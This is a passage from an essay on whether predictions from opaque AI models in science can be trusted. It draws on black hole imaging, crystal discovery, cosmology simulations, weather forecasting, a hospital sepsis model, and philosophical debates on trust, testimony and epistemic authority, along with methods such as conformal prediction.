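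Faults in the theory are harder to rule out. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, the Collaboration compared its simulations with eleven observed facts, and no simulation matched them all. The scientists can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, the computation too coarse or one of the measurements wrong. If an algorithm were trained on these simulations, its possible outputs would probably not include the right one. Doboszewski and Elder are less worried about M87, where a clear class of simulations reproduces the observations. PRIMO is a weighted sum of 20 pictures, which is much easier to follow than a deep network, but it would still inherit the simulations' mistakes. The problem therefore has little to do with whether PRIMO is a black box.

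The thin ring also lies outside the explored domain, since no earlier method had resolved it. PRIMO is not fully independent of earlier methods either. It uses the same 2017 data, and its simulations start from a black hole mass of 6.5 billion suns, a figure that came partly from the 2019 image. PRIMO can rescale its components, which reduces this dependence, but its agreement with the 2019 image is still weaker support than it looks.

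### Agreement and shared errors

Suppose 100 sources have a ring and 100 don't. A method shows a ring for 90 of the sources that have one and, by mistake, for 10 of those that don't. A ring it shows therefore has a 90/(90 + 10) = 90% chance of being real.

If a second method is equally good and makes its mistakes independently of the first, both will show a ring for 81 of the real rings (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and for 1 of the other sources. When both show a ring, it is real with probability 81/82, or about 99%.

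Suppose instead that the same gaps in the data cause errors in both methods, so that in each group eight of each method's ten mistakes are shared and two are its own. Both methods will then show a ring for 88 of the real rings and 8 of the other sources, so a ring shown by both is real in 88 of 96 cases, or about 92%. The second method has raised the figure by less than two percentage points. Adding more methods that share those eight mistakes would never raise it above 92%.

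This problem has arisen in astronomy. In *Hybrid mapping of the Black Hole Shadow in M87*, Carilli and Thyagarajan (2021) found a faint extension to the south-west of the ring. They learned that another team, working separately, had found it too. They called the agreement "not surprising, given we employ the same data". The telescopes' pattern of gaps tends to smear light in that direction, so both teams may have found the same artefact.

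Some critics say the same of the ring itself. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the public data and got a bright core with a jet. They argued that the telescopes had no measurements at a scale of about 40 microarcseconds, and that this gap, combined with the assumption that the source fits in a very small patch of sky, can produce a ring even from a single point of light. *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022) replied that four independent analyses had recovered the ring. That doesn't answer the objection. The critics suggested in a 2024 follow-up that the other rings had the same origin, and answering them required changing what the analyses shared.

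A deep network called GenDIReCT has since helped to do this. Thyagarajan, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Towards independent event horizon imaging of the supermassive black holes in M87*. It turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by combinations of signals in which the errors of individual telescopes cancel out. The team trained it mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of cats, ships and so on, so that it wouldn't learn to expect black holes. They also fixed its settings before running it on M87, which was a sensible precaution because Thyagarajan had already published an image of a ring and knew what to expect.

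In *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026) report that GenDIReCT produced rings from observations in 2017, 2018 and 2021, with an average diameter of 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds. More telescopes had joined by the later years, so the gaps were different. In the best data from each year, the ring appeared whether the algorithm assumed a small patch of sky or one more than three times as wide. The ring was sometimes less clear in the poorer data, which may be why the critics didn't find it. These results support the ring much more strongly than a fifth analysis of the 2017 data would have.

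Independent evidence gave less support to the ring's thinness. For the same day's observations, GenDIReCT's ring was 16 ± 3 microarcseconds thick, against PRIMO's 9.6 ± 0.5. Lai and colleagues conclude that the thickness probably reflects the method more than the black hole. PRIMO's small margin of error covers only the images that its library can produce. Someone who had seen only the PRIMO image could not have known that the ring's diameter deserved more confidence than its thickness. The more opaque algorithm supplied the better independent evidence, because the quality of such evidence depends on where an algorithm's assumptions come from.

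### More predictions than laboratories can test

Astronomers have only a couple of black holes to image and can spend years on each. Chemists using GNoME, a Google DeepMind network that proposes new crystals, have too many predictions to do the same. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystals, about 380,000 of which are theoretically stable, meaning roughly that their atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. A chemist can test a prediction by making the crystal, but this may take months. If each crystal took one month, a thousand laboratories making one at a time would need more than thirty years to make all the stable ones.

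Critics doubt that many of GNoME's proposed materials are worth pursuing. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) summarises an argument by Cheetham and Seshadri that many of the proposals are trivial variants of known materials, or chemically implausible mixtures of many elements. A prediction that a trivial variant is stable could be correct without being much of a discovery.

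When Google DeepMind announced the crystals in 2023, it said that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of them. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared 554,054 of GNoME's structures with a database of known crystals and found 17 that chemists had recently made. The second count is incomplete because it relies on a single database. Neither figure gives a success rate, because the number of failed attempts isn't included. Chemists also don't choose crystals at random, and the ones they succeed in making may be those most like materials they already knew how to make.

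Checking a prediction by calculation takes less work than making the material, but the check is less independent. GNoME was trained on energies that researchers had calculated using quantum mechanics, so when a new calculation agrees with the network, both may be wrong about the real crystal for the same reason. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* used machine learning to judge which structures chemists could make, and passed 347,833 of them on structural grounds. That may help a laboratory decide which structures to try first, but it uses one untested prediction to support another.

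A laboratory could instead pick a few hundred of the predicted crystals at random and try to make them all, which would be similar to the held-out test. Each success would confirm a prediction, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because the crystal might be impossible or the chemists might have used the wrong recipe.

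## The view that trust belongs to people and institutions

Someone who reads that the Hubble archive contains 1,701 asteroid trails is relying on the word of the three astronomers who looked at them. Even independent evidence usually reaches people through a chain of colleagues, reviewers and editors. Some philosophers conclude that belief in a model's prediction also depends on whether someone trustworthy vouches for it.

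### Trust and reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. A climber whose rope snaps may be badly hurt but can't sensibly accuse the rope of betrayal, though she could accuse a partner who dropped the other end to answer the phone. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, builds on this distinction. Only someone who can answer for their actions can betray anyone, so in this sense nobody can trust a neural network, however accurate it is.

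Other philosophers use "trust" more loosely. Philip Nickel thinks people can trust a machine if they believe that it is worth relying on and that they are entitled to rely on it. C. Thi Nguyen thinks a climber can trust a rope by not questioning it. Koskinen doesn't deny that people have such attitudes, but a scientist's attitude toward an instrument doesn't settle whether the scientist has good reason to rely on it.

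Trust and reliance also call for different evidence. We can decide whether to rely on a rope by hanging weights from it to find out how much it holds. No such test shows whether we can trust a colleague to report an embarrassing result, because that depends on the colleague's honesty and on what they stand to lose.

### Why scientists can't check everything

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* translates roughly as "take no one's word for it". Modern scientists can't follow this motto. Making the image of the black hole in M87 required people who run telescopes, people who simulate hot gas and people who write imaging software, and probably none of them could have checked all the others' work.

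The philosopher John Hardwig started the current debate about this in 1985, and later called the trustworthiness of a research community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". The members have to be honest as well as skilled, and Torsten Wilholt adds that they have to make acceptable value judgements. For example, astronomers who label faint streaks must decide whether it is worse to record a cosmic ray as an asteroid or to miss a real asteroid, and everyone who later uses their catalogue relies on that decision.

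Scientists have ways to limit how much they must take on trust from one another. They train newcomers, review one another's papers and are supposed to document their work so that another expert could check it. Durán counts some of these practices as evidence that an algorithm is reliable. But they still require some trust, because peer review works only if the reviewers are honest and thorough.

### Koskinen's argument

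Koskinen thinks that opaque models don't fit this picture of science. Her argument has five steps:

1. Scientists depend on work that they lack the expertise to check. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds for trusting someone who can take responsibility for the work.
2. An opaque model can't take responsibility for anything, so scientists can rely on it but can't trust it.
3. With an ordinary instrument, scientists can trust the people who designed and built it, as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers.
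4. Nobody, including the developers, can follow all the relevant steps by which a deep network reaches an output. So nobody can take full responsibility for how it works.
5. Scientists who use such a network to justify a claim therefore depend on something for which nobody can fully answer.

This conclusion is about a gap in the theory of how science works. It doesn't imply that claims based on deep networks are false, and Koskinen, like Duede, has no objection to using such networks only to find hypotheses.

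Koskinen illustrates how strange a network's mistakes can be with a 2018 experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues. They designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print and place in a scene, causing image classifiers to label the scene as a toaster, whatever else was in it. Scientists would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but they might miss an equally serious mistake that looked plausible.

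Koskinen considers several ways to close the gap. She thinks computational reliabilism describes well how scientists use opaque software, but it doesn't distinguish trust from reliance or establish who is responsible. Another option is to treat a scientist and their software as a single "extended" agent, with the scientist answering for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the human can respond when something goes wrong, which users of an opaque classifier often can't do. Andy Clark drops this condition because people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life and requires justifications that other people can examine. Historians, for instance, don't accept recollections as evidence without question.

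### What it takes to answer for a model

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that science needs trust but rejects step 4. Peters distinguishes two meanings of "taking responsibility" for a system. It could mean understanding everything relevant to how the system produces its outputs, or it could mean designing, monitoring and controlling the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers can do the second without the first.

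Peters argues that the first meaning is too demanding. If a three-year-old damages someone's property, the parents are usually liable, even though they don't know what went on in the child's brain. Under that meaning, researchers couldn't take responsibility even for their own conclusions, because they don't fully know what goes on in their own brains. Peters also worries that companies could use step 4 to deny responsibility for a model on the grounds that nobody understands it.

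The example of the child is not very convincing. A parent who pays for a broken window isn't vouching for the child's story about who broke it. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in a 2024 response, which Peters quotes. She wrote that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for a tool without being able to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it. Taking epistemic responsibility would require someone who could explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications.

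The comparison with researchers is harder to answer. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. To support a diagnosis, she points out plaques in one region and mentions her training on thousands of scans and her excellent record. This seems a good justification, even though it doesn't fully describe what happened in her brain. Peters thinks developers can offer something similar for a network, such as a heatmap, details of its training and its accuracy.

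Koskinen denies that the two are equivalent. One difference is that another radiologist can look at the plaques and judge whether they indicate the disease, which a heatmap doesn't always allow. But the neuroradiologist's training and record are evidence of reliability, and developers can offer the same kind of evidence for a network.

Koskinen and Peters therefore disagree mainly about whether people can answer for a tool without being able to follow how it reaches its outputs. When a statistical check is possible, Peters seems to be right. A scientist who reports that a network was wrong in 3% of 5,000 randomly chosen cases can publish the cases and defend the figure, and if the figure is wrong, critics can show that. This justification is public, and nobody needs to understand the network's weights to examine it.

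Peters's position is weaker when no check is possible. Peters says scientists can trust developers who ensure, among other things, that their model is accurate and that experts have validated it. Without correct answers to compare with the outputs, developers can't show this directly. They can still take responsibility for their procedure, as the team behind GenDIReCT can for fixing the algorithm's settings before running it on M87. Trusting the team is a good reason to believe they did so, but a much weaker reason to believe the ring is real. Peters suggests treating trust as a matter of degree, and accepts that research using opaque models may deserve less of it than purely human research.

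### Witness, instrument or authority

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of source a model is, and this affects who is at fault when it is wrong. Suppose a hospital's network classifies a scan as harmless, a radiologist signs the report, and the patient turns out to have cancer. (How the law would assign liability is a separate question.)

The network might be like a witness. When people learn something by being told it, philosophers call this testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can testify. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing to defend it. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a measuring instrument, but the parrot hasn't made a claim that it could be asked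 to defend.

Sparrow and Flenady think a model's outputs are like the squawks and can justify other people's beliefs only if a person vouches for them. In the hospital, that person is presumably the radiologist, who remains answerable for the report and can't shift the blame to the machine. Sparrow and Flenady recognise that this may be unjust if the radiologist had no way to verify the output.

Sparrow and Flenady also say that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless someone vouches for them. This seems too strong, because a squawk that reliably accompanies red things is evidence for anyone who knows about the connection. They could reply that anyone who relies on this evidence takes responsibility for doing so, which makes the disagreement fairly small. They don't require the person who vouches to understand the machine fully, and suggest it may be enough for someone with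 a record of sound judgement to have seen it work reliably over time. That is much harder when nobody can find out which outputs were right.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, take a less strict view. They describe "quasi-testimony", the idea that devices can assert or testify under some conditions despite differing from people in important ways. This idea makes it more natural to say that a machine told someone something false, but it doesn't by itself make the machine blameworthy.

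If the network is an instrument, its output is a reading. If the reading is wrong, the fault lies with the manufacturer for calibrating the instrument badly or with the user for using it in the wrong conditions, like a nurse who takes a patient's temperature just after the patient has had a hot drink. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, argues that instruments that learn also do some of the inference that scientists used to do. This blurs the boundary between instruments and agents, though Žliobaitė doesn't think it makes AI systems agents in a strong sense.

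Learning also makes it harder to find out whose fault a mistake was. If someone marks a thermometer's scale in the wrong place, other people can find the mark and ask who made it. Nobody chose the network's weights one by one, so the hospital would have to investigate whether the developers' choice of training scans caused the error, and it might never find out. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues for a simpler rule when researchers hand over some of their thinking to AI enhancements, such as neural implants. Under this rule, the researchers are no less responsible for mistakes in what they report, although the designers may sometimes share the responsibility.

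Other philosophers compare the network to an epistemic authority, a source in a much better position to know than the person consulting it. A simple argument supports deferring to such a source completely. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32% of the questions, and the model will be right in 89% of those disagreements. A user who always sides with the model will be right 95% of the time, compared with only 82.5% for a user who follows their own judgement in a random half of the disagreements.

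Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects complete deference, partly because a model may not have considered everything the user knows, and because it shows no hesitation when it is out of its depth. Lange thinks users should normally defer to a system that has proved more reliable than they are, but should withhold or reconsider that deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the range for which people have validated the system;
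- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange describes this as weighing the model's output together with the user's own reasons, but it is closer to complete deference with exceptions, since a user with only ordinary doubts is still supposed to defer. On this account, the radiologist did nothing wrong by accepting the network's answer if none of the exceptions applied. If the patient had a rare condition missing from the validation studies, and the developers had disclosed that gap, the radiologist should have been more careful.

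The first exception covers many of the predictions that nobody can test, so Lange's account supports deferring to a model mainly where a statistical check has already shown that it deserves deference. Lange accepts that few current systems will easily qualify.

Some philosophers doubt that a model can be an authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models can't be epistemic authorities if they can't be held accountable. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison with experts. They say it is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is literally an expert. They also think the same system may be both an instrument and an expert. If so, the hospital can't work out who was at fault just by deciding whether the network is an instrument or an expert.

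### Public trust

Surveys measure how much people trust AI, but they don't show how much trust is justified. The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* describes two national U.S. surveys. Most people were reluctant to use AI to diagnose their own condition, although they saw potential in using it to diagnose cancer. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, surveys of thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 found that they trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was concern about unintended consequences of AI research, so this finding is weak evidence of whether people believe results that other scientists obtain with AI.

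*Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research* addresses that question more directly, with a nationally representative survey of 1,465 people in the UK. While 77% supported public funding for scientific research in general, only 42% supported it for research involving generative AI. The drop was largest among groups that included younger and more scientifically literate people, so a lack of scientific knowledge probably doesn't fully explain it. Between 34% and 40% said they would trust both the science and the scientists less if the research had used generative AI. People might feel differently about a classifier that looks for asteroids, but the answers suggest that scientists who use generative AI may lose some of the public's trust even if the AI makes no mistakes.

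## Does past accuracy carry over to untested cases?

A reliabilist would judge the model by its record of correct predictions, not by public opinion. That record consists of cases that somebody could check, so it can justify a prediction that nobody can check only if the model's accuracy carries over to such cases. Durán would support that assumption with knowledge of the subject and the software. Scorzato and Duede doubt that anyone can tell how far the accuracy carries over without some understanding of the model.

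Nobody can measure a model's accuracy on cases that can't be checked, but researchers can simulate the problem using cases whose answers are known. They choose cases that differ from the training data in some known way, withhold the answers from the model, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

### One universe and several simulations

Cosmologists want to use maps of galaxies to estimate Ωₘ, the share of the universe's energy that is matter, and σ₈, a measure of how unevenly matter clumps together. There is only one real universe and its true values are unknown, so cosmologists train networks on simulated universes in which they set both numbers themselves. Every simulation has to simplify how exploding stars and black holes push gas around, and research groups simplify it differently. The CAMELS project has run thousands of simulations using several of these approaches, so that people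 can train a network on simulations from one approach and test it on simulations from another.

The early results were poor. *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2022) reports networks that estimated Ωₘ precisely from the properties of a single galaxy but failed on galaxies from the other family. In *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022), networks trained on a family called IllustrisTNG gave values that were too high on one called SIMBA, and networks trained on SIMBA gave values that were too low on IllustrisTNG. Maps of all the matter, including dark matter, at first looked more promising. A network trained on IllustrisTNG maps also recovered both numbers from SIMBA maps, which was a decent reason to expect it to work on a third family. But *The CAMELS project* (2023) reports that the network's values for σ₈ were biased on the next family tested, ASTRID. The paper speculates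 that the network relied on a complicated feature that the first two families happened to share.

In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) added a family of simulations with a different treatment of exploding stars. They ran a network that other researchers had trained on 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations on 201 of their own, without retraining it. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which count large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

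| Simulations tested | Error in Ωₘ | Error in σ₈ |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the training data | 0.035 | 0.093 |
| All 201 CROCODILE simulations | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| The 155 with a familiar number of galaxies | 0.053 | 0.107 |

Over all 201 simulations, the network did no better than always guessing the average value. Most of its poor performance on Ωₘ came from 46 simulations with more galaxies than any in the training set. This is mildly encouraging, because anyone can count the galaxies in a map without knowing the right answer, and could have set those 46 aside in advance.

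The count would not have revealed the other problem, which is that the network's uncertainty estimates did not grow along with its errors. For σ₈, the squared error averaged about 25 times what those estimates implied, even after Nagamine and colleagues left out the three worst simulations. Among the 155 familiar simulations, it was still about 22 times what they implied.

A network trained on one family of simulations can work on others. Nagamine and colleagues mention earlier tests on galaxies in which a network trained on ASTRID worked on the other families, but networks trained on IllustrisTNG or SIMBA did not. Researchers learned this by testing the networks on simulations with known answers, which they can't do for the real universe because its answers are unknown.

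### Storms and heat beyond the record

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, so researchers can test how a model performs on events unlike those in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on records from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. Another was trained without any samples that contained a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above (the scale runs from 1 to 5), and others excluded such storms from only one ocean basin. The team then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

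All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather. But the one trained without any strong cyclones couldn't forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The versions trained without strong storms in only one basin could still forecast them there. A user who looked only at average accuracy would not have seen this difference.

Other researchers reported that well-known AI models underestimate record heat, cold and wind, and do so by more the further the weather goes beyond the record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that this is partly an effect of how people chose the cases. The models give a single forecast that approximates the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that 38, 40 and 42 degrees are equally likely tomorrow. The best such forecast is 40, but anyone who later looks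 only at the days that reached 42 will find it two degrees too low each time.

A fairer test uses models that produce many possible forecasts, and counts false alarms as well as missed records. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such models with the European weather centre's physics-based system, using temperatures and winds over land in 2022. Two days ahead, the AI models' scores for record heat were 18% to 34% better. For heat at least two local standard deviations beyond the old record, they were 55% to 62% better. The AI models also did better on record cold. On record wind, three did better and the fourth, a small model called GenCast-mini, did 29% worse.

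The result for extreme heat is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 observations went that far beyond the record, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. Much of the AI models' advantage came from not forecasting such heat when it didn't happen, whereas the physics-based system forecast it about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 observations, WeatherNext 2, one of the leading AI models, scored 18% worse than the physics-based system.

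The models' measured accuracy also depended on what their forecasts were checked against. Weather isn't measured at every point on the map, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of it. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to a different reconstruction, three of the four AI models went from better than the physics-based system at ordinary two-day temperature forecasts to at least 43% worse. Those three had been trained on the first reconstruction and may have learned its quirks along with the weather.

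Still, the evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI models fail on extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also finds that the AI models miss fewer heat records than the raw physics-based forecasts. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two AI models in operational use had a larger advantage near the cyclones than over the globe as a whole. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a system running live since June 2025 predicts cyclone tracks with the same accuracy as the best global models, but more than a day further ahead. These results don't conflict with the FourCastNet experiment, because these models' training data still included the strong storms.

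### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, from studies at three sites, but a 2021 study at the University of Michigan found only 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three outside studies with more than 900,000 patients in total and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

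One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by following the doctor. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, also mention that the developer's definition of sepsis didn't match the clinical criteria.

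Epic released a new version in 2022, and this time hospital data supported the developer's figures. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues followed about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. But each health system had first adjusted the new model to its own past patients, so the result is better evidence for adjusting a model locally than for trusting accuracy measured elsewhere.

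The same score also meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan but at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A patient who scored 20 would have set off the alarm in Michigan but not in the other three systems. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds didn't develop sepsis. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

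### Equal scores, different models

The sepsis model was used on different patients. Another problem, which Duede raised, is that networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020.

Suppose a disease has two signs, a high level of some chemical in the blood and low blood pressure. In a test set of 1,000 patients, the two signs point to the same diagnosis for 980, and that diagnosis is right for 930 of them. For the other 20, each sign is right ten times. One network has learned to use the blood test and another the blood pressure, and both score 94%. At a new hospital, many patients take drugs that lower blood pressure, so the signs conflict for 300 of every 1,000 patients, and the blood test is right for 240 of those. If the signs are as accurate as before when they agree, the first network will be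 right about 90% of the time and the second about 72%.

Nothing in the test favoured the first network. The developers may not know that they had a choice, since the network they get can depend on the random numbers that training starts with. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, notes that training the same network twice on the same data won't give exactly the same result. D'Amour and colleagues retrained a network that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, changing only the random starting point. The resulting networks did about equally well on the standard test, but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

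This is awkward for reliabilism because users have the same evidence for both networks in the example, yet on Durán's definition only the one that is reliable at the new hospital justifies belief. A simple precaution is to train several copies and run them all on the new patients, which requires no labels. If the copies disagree, the training data did not determine the predictions for these patients. Agreement does not show that the copies are reliable, since they may all have learned to use the blood pressure.

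### Conformal prediction

Some methods attach a guarantee to individual predictions, but the guarantee depends on an assumption about how the new case relates to the old ones. Vladimir Vovk and others developed the best known method, conformal prediction, which turns a single answer into a range that should contain the truth with a chosen probability. For example, a forecaster could use it to produce ranges that should contain the actual temperature 90% of the time.

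1. Take a trained model and 99 days that played no part in its training and whose temperatures are known. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each day an error score, here the number of degrees by which the model's forecast missed.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 3.1 degrees.
4. For a new day, add and subtract 3.1 from the forecast. A forecast of 21 degrees becomes a range from 17.9 to 24.1.

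The reasoning behind step 3 takes only a few lines. The new day also has an error score, though nobody knows it yet, so there are 100 scores altogether. If the new day is just another day like the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range contains the true temperature whenever the new score is no larger than the 90th of the old ones, which means whenever its rank is 90 or lower. The chance of that is 90 in 100. (Ties can only raise it.)

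The assumption that the new day is like the other 99 is called exchangeability. Formally, it means that shuffling the order of the 100 cases would not change the probability of what was observed. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. Like Hoeffding's inequality, the argument requires no assumptions about how the model works. It holds even for a bad model, though the ranges will be very wide.

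The 90% is an average in two ways. It averages over the calibration days that the forecaster might have happened to draw. With 99 independent days, the ranges based on one particular draw will usually contain the truth somewhere between 83% and 95% of the time. It also averages over kinds of case. If a tenth of the days are stormy, and the ranges contain the truth on 95% of ordinary days but only 45% of stormy ones, the overall rate is

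0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The guarantee holds across all days, even though the range is wrong on most stormy days. A forecaster who has thought of storms can calibrate the range on stormy days alone, if there are enough of them. For kinds of cases nobody has thought of, only the overall figure is available.

People can test exchangeability when the answers arrive later. If only 70 of the next 100 ranges contain the truth, something has changed. When no answers arrive, they can still compare the new inputs with the calibration inputs, which would have exposed the overcrowded simulations in the cosmology test. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and they know how it changed, they can correct for it by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. But a change in how inputs relate to answers may not show up in the inputs, because two worlds can match in everything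 a tester sees and still differ in the truth.

### How uncertain is the model itself?

Another approach is to estimate how much a prediction would change if the network's weights were slightly different but fitted the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Computing these ranges exactly is infeasible for a large network, so researchers approximate them.

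Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, an October preprint, start from a network that somebody has already trained. Some combinations of its weights affect the fit to the data much more than others. They find the few combinations with the strongest effect and let the weights vary along each of them at random, following a bell curve with

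variance = 1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²).

Here λ measures how sharply the fit worsens along that combination, σ₀² is the variance before any data are used, and β sets how much weight the data get. A large λ means that the data tightly constrain the combination, so it may vary only a little. Each altered network then makes a prediction for the new case, and the spread of these predictions gives the range.

Edeling and Coveney choose how many combinations to vary by adding them one at a time until the 90% ranges contain at least 90% of the answers in a held-out set. Three were enough for a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete. With the standard Bayesian choice of β, which makes the weights look more certain as the data grow, even 50 combinations gave ranges that contained only about 60% of the answers. Getting usable ranges by varying so few combinations is a practical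 gain. But the 90% result doesn't show how the ranges would do on a new kind of concrete, because they tuned the method to reach that target and the held-out mixtures came from the same dataset of 1,030 as the training ones.

The method also assumes that the plausible networks all lie close to the trained one. Edeling and Coveney call the result "a pragmatic, local posterior estimate around one trained solution". Underspecification is a problem for this assumption, because a network that uses a different sign of the disease may be far from the trained one. People can test the assumption in part by training other copies from scratch and checking whether their predictions fall inside the method's range. The science writer Roger Highfield, who has co-written other work with Coveney, writes in *How Science Works* (2026) that the method doesn't make AI generally trustworthy, and that nobody has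 yet shown that it can detect when a chatbot makes things up.

### What agreement between models can reveal

If labels are missing, researchers can also try to estimate a model's accuracy from how often it agrees with another model. Take two models that answer the same yes-or-no question about a set of scans. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Whenever they agree, both are right or both are wrong. It follows that

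average error rate = half the rate of disagreement + the rate at which both are wrong.

A hospital can count how often two models disagree without knowing the correct diagnoses. Suppose they disagree on 18% of scans. If they have the same error rate and make their mistakes independently, both are wrong on 1% of scans, and each has an error rate of 9% + 1% = 10%. If both are wrong on 15% of scans, their average error rate is 24%, but they still disagree on 18%. The error rate estimated from disagreements therefore depends on the assumption about shared mistakes. The hospital can measure shared mistakes on old scans with known diagnoses, but it can't tell whether both models make a new mistake on the new scans.

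A related method, average thresholded confidence, needs only one model. If the model is right on 94% of labelled scans, the hospital finds the confidence level that 94% of those scans exceed. If only 88% of the new scans exceed it, the hospital estimates that accuracy has fallen to 88%. This assumes that confidence and correctness are related in the same way on the new scans as on the labelled ones. Such an assumption failed for the cosmology network, whose errors grew without a matching increase in its stated uncertainty.

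Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Evaluate* that methods like these need fresh tuning or training for every new model. Their system, MetaEvaluator, learns how accuracy tends to fall as data change, using a pool of models whose accuracy on many altered datasets is already known. It can then estimate how accurate a model outside that pool will be on unlabeled data. They report that its estimates are close to the true accuracy.

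This assumes that the new change resembles the ones in the collection. For images, Pham and colleagues altered features such as the lighting, background or weather, and discarded any picture that no longer showed the right object. That is sensible for photographs of objects, but it means the system has been trained only on changes in how things look. This training would not have prepared it for a hospital that starts treating some patients earlier, so that the same scan now goes with a better outcome.

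### A reason to expect the pattern to last

Under all of these assumptions, the new cases are like the old ones in some respect. People who know the subject can sometimes tell which respects matter, but this is rarely clear from the data alone.

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. The area around the city got 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. Five days ahead, two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, had forecast more than 50 mm, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm. Storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) suspected that the models had learned from those storms instead of extrapolating from lighter rain, as they appeared to have done.

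They tested this on GraphCast by continuing its training on altered data. They capped the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm and left Dubai's own records unchanged. If GraphCast had been extrapolating from local rain, this should not have affected its forecast for Dubai. Instead, the altered model predicted only slightly more than 30 mm there. It still predicted the winds and pressure correctly, and its average accuracy over 72 other dates in 2024 barely changed. The experiment showed that the rainfall forecast depended on similar storms elsewhere, without anyone having to interpret the model's weights.

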